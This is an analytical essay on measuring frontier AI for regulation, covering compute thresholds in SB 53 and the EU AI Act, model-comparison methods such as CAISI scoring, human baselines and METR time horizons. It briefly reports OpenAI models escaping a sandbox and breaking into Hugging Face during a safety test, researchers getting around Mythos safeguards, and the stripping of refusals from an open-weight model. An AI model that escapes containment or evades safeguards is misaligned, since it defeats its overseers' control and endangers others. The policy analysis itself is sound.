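backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. California's SB 53 also counts those stages towards its threshold, so the models concerned do seem to fall below it. backslashN worries that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters could fail if dangerous models need so little compute. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶.

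McCandlish named no models and gave no individual figures, and Anthropic has an interest in the debate. But the company knows its own training runs, and nobody outside it has better evidence. The disclosure is the clearest sign so far that a 10²⁶ threshold can miss models at or near the frontier.

A single model above the compute threshold is enough to bring a company under SB 53, so Anthropic could be covered even if some of its models fall below the threshold. But under the law's definitions, it could release a highly capable model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations without publishing the report required for a frontier model.

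Anthropic's spending also shows how little one training run reveals about a company. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than $100 million a day, and $100 million was the cost threshold for a single training run in California's vetoed SB 1047.

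McCandlish also said that, by relying on 10²⁶ alone, the rules had missed this summer's break-in by OpenAI's models at the software company Hugging Face. Compute doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that a state emergency official told legislators in August that the incident didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, which is based on the type of incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. On that account, a compute threshold of 10²⁵ wouldn't have made the incident reportable either.

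A state review published on November 18 would address that gap more directly. As summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout development, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. None of these main recommendations sets a new compute threshold. The review also recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, whereas SB 53's coverage depends first on the size of a training run.

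### The dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 but described the bill's 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers, IT之家 reports. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which he considered reasonable. The company believes it trains models more efficiently and would therefore have more of them between the two thresholds.

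David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is now far too low. In October he attacked a draft federal bill that used this threshold, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

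Sacks and McCandlish imply very different amounts of compute for frontier models. By Sacks's figure, a model at 10²⁵ used 1 percent of the compute of a leading model, so regulating the two together sounds odd. But if a frontier model took 5 × 10²⁵, which would fit McCandlish's statement, a model at 10²⁵ used a fifth as much and could be a close competitor.

Both could be right about different models. Ryan Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview was also about 10²⁷, and McCandlish was referring only to most Claude models. But Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals. Even if a few models reach 10²⁷, others can evidently do frontier work with less than a tenth of that, so the size of the biggest run isn't enough to decide where the threshold should be.

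Sacks's point about small firms is stronger. The 2025 forecasts imply that by the end of 2028 about twice as many models will exceed 10²⁵ as exceed 10²⁶. Training at the lower threshold will also get cheaper, so more start-ups will be able to afford it. A fixed compliance cost would take a larger share of their budgets than of large firms' budgets, even if the lower threshold caught more of Anthropic's models.

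This matters less if the law also has a size test for companies. McCandlish described the proposal as one for large developers. With a revenue test like SB 53's, a start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would have only the lighter duties, or none if the law exempted small companies. Without such a test, Sacks's objection would be hard to answer.

The harm from each kind of error also depends on what the law requires. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy. If a law mostly requires disclosure, flagging a harmless model wastes some staff time, while missing a strong one means the government doesn't get the evidence it set out to collect. For such a law, 10²⁵ combined with a company size test looks better than 10²⁶. The case for this threshold, as for any compute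 threshold, would be weaker in a licensing rule.

### Should Europe raise its threshold?

The EU already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so the question there is whether to raise it. The AI Act directs the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, though, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise it.

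The strongest argument for raising the threshold is the regulator's workload. About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by April 2025, and Kumar and Manning warn that governments may hire too few staff to apply their rules if they underestimate how many models will pass the threshold. A threshold of 10²⁶ would also match the American laws, so a developer could use one calculation in both Europe and the United States.

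McCandlish's disclosure is a strong argument against the EU adopting a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of this year's Claude models would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission could still designate them individually, but the burden of proof would shift from the developer to the Commission.

Europe also has less need to set the threshold precisely, because the Commission can exempt older models such as Llama 3.1 405B. If it receives too many exemption requests, it could publish a simple standard that exempts models that have fallen behind, but not new models that train efficiently.

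### Revising or replacing the number

SB 53 relies on regular revision. Each year, the California Department of Technology will make recommendations on the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department accepted public comments for the first round until June 1, 2026, six months before McCandlish's disclosure. It must also follow any definition in federal law that is consistent with SB 53's purposes, so the outcome of the dispute in Washington could also decide California's compute threshold.

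The statute's criteria favor keeping compute as the measure because it is simple and usable before training, while capability tests are neither. However, developers' secrecy makes compute difficult for outsiders to verify. The statute also requires the department to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier", which does little to address a model that reaches last year's dangerous abilities with less compute.

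Yearly revision would work better if the department could act on its own findings. At the current rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds in a year, so a recommendation that spends a year in the Legislature would be badly out of date. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have allowed revision without new legislation from 2027. Legislators removed a similar power from SB 53 in a set of changes that, according to the California State Assembly, were meant to address opponents' concerns. The same changes excluded models below the compute threshold, so legislators accepted that the law would miss some risky models in return for a narrower scope.

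A relative threshold, such as one covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run, would adjust as runs grew and keep the number of covered models manageable without a new law. But one company's training run could then change what its rivals must report. Suppose the largest run is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵. If another developer then uses 2 × 10²⁷ for a run, the threshold rises to 2 × 10²⁶. Every model below that would no longer be covered, including most of this year's Claude models, even though they would be as capable as before. Developers would also struggle to predict before training whether a rival's run would change their status, and the regulator would need an accurate figure for the largest run in the world.

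Another option is to measure ability more directly. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, a model's error in predicting text before its later training. Developers would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published the company's own loss figures. He welcomed the proposal but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

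Loss has a clear advantage over compute, because a developer that finds a more efficient training method reaches a lower loss and so reaches the limit sooner. But, as Kaplan notes, loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, where models learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. A loss threshold would miss gains from that stage, as would a count of pre-training operations. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text for their figures to be comparable.

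Tests of finished models would reflect gains from every stage of training and could measure dangerous skills directly. However, they can only be run after training, and testing every small model would be expensive. A low compute threshold could limit the number of models to test, which is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend. This approach would still miss a dangerous model below the threshold unless officials could also select models for testing on other grounds, as the European Commission can.

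Lawmakers could also regulate companies instead of individual models. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists several signs of a company's size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, and more than 500 staff working on AI. Training compute above 10²⁶ is also on the list, and a state commission could adjust it.

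Such rules fit the evidence from Anthropic well. A company that spends $10 billion a quarter on computing is clearly a major developer, whatever the size of its latest training run, and better algorithms won't take it below the threshold. Counting money raised also covers a start-up that has raised huge sums from investors but has no sales, which SB 53's revenue test would exempt from the heavier duties.

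Rules that target companies work worst for small teams that build strong models cheaply, which is why Bommasani and colleagues rejected headcount as a general test. These rules can also burden a large company whose AI is harmless, such as one that sells advertising software. The initiative addresses this by adding a separate requirement about the capability of the company's systems. To cover small teams, regulators would still need a way to regulate a model based on what it can do, regardless of who made it or how much computation it took.

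## What does it mean to say that one model is as capable as another?

Another yardstick, *named-model equivalence*, describes what a model can do by naming a familiar model that does about the same. A legislator who hears that a model scored 46 percent on a test of abstract reasoning probably can't tell whether that is impressive. If she has used GPT-5 for a year and hears that the new model performs like it, she can recall which jobs GPT-5 did well and where it went wrong.

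### Named models in law and policy

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier without disclosing its training compute, so it was easier to name the model than to give a compute figure. But the letter gave no test for "more powerful", so a lab planning a new model would have had to decide for itself whether the pause applied.

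A year later, California legislators tried to put a comparison into law. The April 2024 draft of SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that developers could reasonably expect it to match a 10²⁶ model of 2024 on common benchmarks. This second test would have covered later models that reached the 2024 level with less compute through better algorithms. But nobody had released a model known to have used more than 10²⁶ operations, so developers would have had to guess how one would perform. The legislature dropped the performance test before passing the bill that August, and kept only compute and cost.

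The April draft also used comparison to excuse models from the rules. A developer could claim an exemption before training if it expected its model to score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The new model's general capability also could not exceed that of the comparison model. A developer that got this wrong in good faith had 30 days after training to report the error, and had to stop running the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

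The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has a similar provision. A developer may skip outside evaluation for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already gone through a full risk assessment. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on the relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference likely to raise the risk.

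These exemptions use comparison more soundly than the 2023 letter did. A new model qualifies only if it doesn't beat the reference model on any of the tests, so a poor mathematics score can't offset a good score in virology. But the protection depends on which tests are used, and SB 1047's draft relied on benchmarks of general performance, which might not have included virology.

Other definitions compare a model with the whole field. The Frontier Model Forum, quoted in Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026), defines a frontier model as one that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", so a model eight months behind the leader can still qualify. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House's unpublished testing framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either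 term.

In June 2026 the US government named specific models in an order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to "the Mythos or Fable models", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

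An order like this lists products, so it needs no measurement, but it also leaves out an equally capable model from another company. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) raised the related worry that the action could set a precedent for other developers, who had no stated capability level to check their own models against.

The phrase "Mythos-class" suggests such a level, but it began as Anthropic's own label, as Masnick and Gellis describe in *Mythos stories*. APRA, which supervises Australia's banks and insurers, came close to using Mythos as a unit of capability when it wrote to them about cyber threats from "high capability AI frontier models such as Anthropic Mythos". That wording is clear enough for a warning, but a bank that had to treat such models differently would need to know which other models counted.

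### From test scores to months

CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, has published the most detailed official method for comparing models. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says the administration's AI Action Plan directs the center to evaluate leading Chinese models.

CAISI starts by giving every model the same tasks. It then combines the results with a formula from educational testing, known as item response theory, that estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that the model solves the task is

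p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Under this method, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at it. The method accounts for how hard each task is, whereas a plain average of scores treats every task alike. It can also place models on one scale even if some were not given every test.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. GPT-5.5's odds of success are therefore 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76 percent.

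To convert a difference in points into a difference in time, CAISI plots each country's leading models by release date and fits a straight line to each group. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag, which was about eight months in May 2026.

Other composites work in a similar way. When Epoch AI launched its Capabilities Index in 2025, it set the scale by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so even its numerical scores depend on named models.

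How many months one model lags another depends heavily on which tests go into the composite score. The table gives invented scores for the leading American model on three dates, and for a Chinese model released on the third date.

| Model | Released | Mathematics | Hacking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US leader | January | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| US leader | July | 84 | 32 | 58 |
| US leader | Next January | 96 | 56 | 76 |
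| Chinese model | Next January | 90 | 26 | 58 |

In mathematics, the Chinese model's score of 90 is halfway between the American scores for July and the next January, so it is three months behind. In hacking, its score of 26 is halfway between the first two American scores, so it is nine months behind. On the average of the two tests, it is six months behind. If the evaluator added a second mathematics test with the same results and averaged all three tests, the lag would fall to a little over five months, though neither country's models had changed. CAISI guards against this by giving equal weight to each of its five subject areas, however many tests each contains. It also chose its tests before seeing the results.

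The lag also depends on how fast the leader is improving. If the American average had risen from 58 to 76 in three months instead of six, the same 18-point gap would be a lag of three months. The lag can therefore shrink because the follower is catching up or because the leader has sped up.

Real estimates vary as much as the invented ones. In CAISI's two comparisons, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and four months behind on cyber tasks, measured by release dates.

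Estimates of how far Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, lagged behind American models differed even more. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the lag at a couple of weeks and noted that Kimi trailed only two American models in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at four months or more, with a median guess of six. He also thought Kimi probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use, so benchmarks would understate the lag.

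### Two models that tie on average

Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a website, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week after Kimi K3's release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it was behind the strongest models in hacking. The British and American testers gave models 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked them to build attacks. The most serious outcome was the ability to run any code on the target, which Kimi never achieved and the strongest models achieved on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

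In a second test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. But it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. An official who heard only that Kimi was well behind might have missed this risk. A lag measures only the distance from the leader, so a model that is months behind can still be dangerous if the leader is far more capable than a model needs to be to cause serious harm.

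Even saying that two models are "equally good at hacking" can be too broad. In CAISI's July tests, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 percent of hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 65.6 percent. But on building attacks from known browser flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent. Someone who knew only the puzzle results would have judged GPT-5.5 the greater threat.

### When the unit changes

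Developers keep changing and withdrawing models, so a model is a less stable yardstick than a physical unit such as the kilogram. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, two years after the open letter had used it as a limit. The name "Mythos" referred to Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November. Few policymakers have used any of these models, because Anthropic restricts access. "As capable as Mythos" therefore mostly reminds them of news coverage, whereas a comparison with GPT-4 once reminded them of using the model.

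A model's score also depends on how the tester runs it. CAISI used a prompt from GLM-5.2's developer for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI also limits how much text a model may read and write per task. It thinks such limits, together with its prompts and tools, probably explain why its scores on one software test are lower than other evaluators'. Effort settings, which control how long a model works on an answer, can also distort a comparison. thezvi points out that Kimi K3's published scores all came from its maximum setting, where it typically used far more text than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol did in similar tests. Models that tie under those conditions might not tie if they were limited to the same amount of text.

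### One model with two names

Safeguards complicate the comparison. For example, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's announcement, "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to the public. Organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

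The training compute behind the two models is the same, and they should score about the same on a mathematics test. Fable could score much lower on a test of building cyberattacks, because its safeguards would probably intervene. Masnick and Gellis describe how the earlier Fable 5 handed suspicious requests to one of Anthropic's older Opus models, so anyone who asked Fable 5 to attack a browser might have been testing Opus instead.

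Journalists' descriptions of the June versions could lead readers to opposite conclusions. The Next Web (2026) called Fable 5 "the public-facing version of the same model" as Mythos 5, while Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* called it "a weaker version of Mythos". The first description fits the underlying model, and the second fits what an ordinary user could get from it.

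The difference mattered in the export-control dispute. The June order followed reports that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, and anyone who gets around them has the full abilities of Mythos. On June 26 the Commerce Department let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again but kept its restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Keeping the supposedly weaker product off the market longer makes sense if officials trusted the vetting of Mythos users more than the safeguards on a model open to everyone.

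Government test reports mostly compare underlying ability. For their capability tests, CAISI and its British counterpart turned off the filters and other outer safeguards on the leading American models, which the public can't do. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, so users can run it without such filters and remove the refusals its developer trained into it. Even with those refusals in place, it never declined to help build attacks in ten tests. GLM-5.2 would therefore be more useful to a criminal than a closed American model of equal ability.

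The comparison an official needs depends on the threat. An official worried about thieves copying a model's parameters needs to know how it performs without safeguards. One worried about misuse by ordinary customers needs to know what they can get from the product as sold, including by using known tricks to avoid its safeguards.

### The case for comparing models

Despite these problems, comparing models is a much more direct measure of capability than training compute, as the mathematics scores of DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 405B showed.

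Outsiders can also make the comparison without the developer's records. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers without needing to know how many chips Z.ai had used or for how long.

Estimates in months also help with planning. The UK institute has put open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If a closed model gains a new hacking skill in January, a hospital or power company might expect an open model to have it between May and August, and could schedule its security work around that. An estimate based on that particular skill would be better than one based on overall ability.

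Lawmakers would need the same precision to use a named model as a legal threshold. They would have to specify the version, the tests, the tools and budget, and whether the safeguards were on, and keep the scores on file after the developer withdrew the model. The threshold would then be a set of test scores, and the model's name would give everyone else a rough idea of what those scores meant.

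## What does "human-expert level" mean?

Policymakers who have never used Mythos have probably hired an accountant or seen a doctor, so they have some idea of what a human expert can do. *Expert parity* is the claim that a system performs a stated task as well as qualified humans. People often leave out the task and say only that a model has reached "human-expert level", a phrase that can mean at least four things.

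Suppose a company says it has built an expert-level AI accountant. It may mean that the model scored higher than accountants on an exam, that judges found its finished accounts as good as a professional's, or that it completes bookkeeping tasks that take an accountant three hours. Or it may mean that a firm could give the model an accountant's whole job, including deciding what to do when a client sends only half of his receipts. A model could pass the exam easily and still handle that client badly.

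Job titles obscure what these claims cover. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is about tasks, and OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

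### What "PhD-level" leaves unsaid

A PhD shows that someone has completed original research, usually over several years and in a narrow field. When people call a model "PhD-level", the evidence is often its score on exam questions with known answers. A high score in chemistry, for example, shows extensive knowledge of the subject, but not the ability to choose a research problem or notice that a contaminated sample has spoiled a month of results.

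The phrase "human-expert level" also doesn't specify the field of expertise. A PhD virologist may know little organic chemistry, and the PhD biologists in Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview had no weapons expertise.

A fuller claim might read: "The model answered 71 percent of 200 organic chemistry questions correctly. Twelve people with doctorates in the subject, who had web access and 30 minutes per question, averaged 64 percent." These figures are invented, but a reader could check a claim like this and see that it provides little evidence about the ability to run a laboratory.

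### How to build a human baseline

A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same test as the model. The evaluator has to decide whom to recruit, how many people to test, what to pay them, how much time to allow and which tools to permit. Any of these choices can change the human score enough to determine whether the model beats it.

"Human" scores can come from very different groups of people. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity who average about five years' relevant experience. ReliabilityBench, a test that includes arithmetic, geography and science questions, used 189 residents of the United States and Britain aged 19 to 78. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that its dataset has no information on individual participants, so researchers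 can't, for example, separate participants with science degrees from the rest.

Small groups give uncertain averages. Suppose ten experts average 60 percent on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points, a measure of how widely their scores vary. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average of all such experts is then

60 ± 2.26 × 15/√10, or about 49 to 71

A model that scores 68 has beaten the average of these ten people but may not beat the average expert. If 100 experts had produced the same average and spread, the interval would be 57 to 63, and the model would be clearly ahead of the average expert.

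Pay and time limits affect how hard people try. METR paid its testers extra for speed or success. People who get a flat fee per question have a reason to guess and move on, which would make the model look better by comparison. Evaluators rarely report these conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 tests for models that interpret images and found that 49 included a human baseline, but only one of those stated a time limit.

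The human score on a test also depends on how the questions were chosen. Kelly and colleagues designed *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) to be easy for people, starting from questions that some model had already got wrong. Four people tried each of 315 candidate questions using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and got 80.3 percent right. The researchers then dropped questions that fewer than three of the four had solved. On the 136 original questions that made the final test, the human score was 90.8 percent. This selection suits a test of whether models fail at easy things, but the 90.8 percent is a score on questions chosen partly because people could answer them.

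The ban on calculators and web search put people under the same conditions as the models. That makes sense for comparing unaided ability, but experts at work have both tools and can often ask a colleague.

Evaluators also have to choose whether to compare a model with the average person or the best. *AGIEval* (2023), a collection of questions from exams such as the SAT and China's college entrance test, reports scores for both the average test taker and the top 1 percent on several of its exams. A model can fall between the two, as Mythos Preview did when it reached the top quarter of Dyno's RNA specialists but not the level of the best.

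*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommends that developers disclose most of these choices. They should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the evaluator recruited them and what resources they could use. They should also report any differences between the human test and the AI test, and justify using a statistic other than the average. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable gaps. It suggested that developers could improve their reports considerably just by adopting one another's best practices.

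Some evaluators prefer not to use a human baseline. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build financial spreadsheets, argues that a human pass rate would depend on how experienced the people were, how much time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work. The benchmark instead requires correct results and limits how often an agent may break professional conventions. This works well in a field with agreed standards. An employer can use the result to judge whether a spreadsheet is good enough, but not whether the average analyst would have done better.

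### From human hours to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task, so the measure expresses a model's ability in a familiar unit, hours.

METR first times skilled contractors, who get the same instructions and tools as the AI and are asked to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, so the task counts as two hours long. If nobody has a usable time, a researcher estimates the length.

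The model then attempts each task several times, and METR records how often it succeeds. Success usually falls as tasks get longer. To describe that fall, METR fits a curve with the same shape as the one CAISI uses to compare models. In simplified form, the probability of success on a task that takes people *t* hours is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that best match the results. For the invented results below, h = 8 hours and β = 1 fit closely.

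| Time the task takes people | Observed success rate | Success rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 95% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 79% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 51% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% | 20% |

This model has a 50 percent horizon of eight hours and an 80 percent horizon of two. For other models, METR (2026) gives the 80 percent horizon as

h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If β were 0.5, success would fall more gradually as tasks got longer, and the 80 percent horizon would be 30 minutes. Two models with "eight-hour" horizons can therefore differ fourfold in the length of task they complete 80 percent of the time.

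An eight-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people eight hours. People often misread it as the time a model can work alone, but AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50 percent figure is an average, and success rates vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

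### How reliable are the hours?

Measured horizons have grown quickly. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 11 hours 59 minutes. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model solved nearly all the tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit.

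METR had tried to keep its task set from becoming too easy. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Within months the new set was also too easy. When METR added results for an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left those out, the horizon for Opus 4.6 dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is very good at that type of problem. A law that applied to models with a horizon of at least eight hours would have covered Opus 4.6 only if the public tasks were counted.

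The human completion times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

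The growth rate is more dependable than the hours themselves. ErnestScribbler's variations changed the *doubling time*, how long the longest horizon takes to double, by less than 10 percent. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at about seven months since 2019 and thought it might have shortened since 2024. A November report by Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), gives four months.

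Even if AI time horizons double at a steady rate, the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete doesn't necessarily rise steadily. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises with length. An increase in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than an increase from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold.

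METR also designs its tasks to be more self-contained than most jobs, with clearer criteria for success. Its testers are therefore more like new hires than people who know a project well. An experienced employee might finish the same work much faster, which is one reason METR rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon means AI can do a day of professional work.

Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that this matters a great deal. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, which implies a 50 percent horizon of roughly three hours on this work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

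Naam's ratios need some caution because they compare the companies' data with horizons inferred from the models' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, not measured directly by METR. Some tasks in a real company may also be impossible or badly explained, though employees get badly explained tasks too. And a few failures on short tasks can sharply lower an 80 percent horizon. Still, a gap of more than thirtyfold is too large to ignore.

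### Above and below human level at once

Four recent tests give very different impressions of how AI compares with people. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and judges compared the results with a human professional's work. *Humanity's First Exam* tests easy questions, and the Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory knowledge. The newer freelance scores below come from Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

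| Test | AI result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *TheoPhysEval* | GPT-6 Astra: 49 of 50 correct | A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less |
| Remote Labor Index | Best agent in October 2025: 2.5%; Fable 5.2 in November 2026: 41.3%; GPT-6 Astra: 20.8% | The score is the share of projects judged at least as good as a professional's |
| *Humanity's First Exam* | Five best models: 96% to 98% on one try, 86% on average when they had to be consistently right | People: 90.8% on one try |
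| Virology Capabilities Test | Mythos Preview: 0.574 | Experts averaged 0.221 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent in physics and 20.8 percent in freelance work. Calling it "expert-level" would be fair for the physics calculations, which cost less than $3 each on average, but badly wrong for the freelance projects. It also found errors in some of the human physics solutions, so several answers that the researchers first marked wrong turned out to be right. Answer keys written by experts become less reliable for grading models as the models overtake those experts.

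The freelance score is easy to misread because 100 percent would be far above parity. If a second freelancer of equal skill did every project, fair judges should rate her work at least as good as the first's at least half the time. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, which is not far below 50 percent. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9 percent, and a policymaker relying on last year's figure of 2.5 percent would be badly out of date.

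On *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models beat people on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of a question. This drop doesn't show that they are below human level, because the people answered only the original questions and nobody tested their consistency. The lower figure is still more useful for most purposes, because a clerk who reads a form correctly one day and wrongly the next causes trouble even if her average is high.

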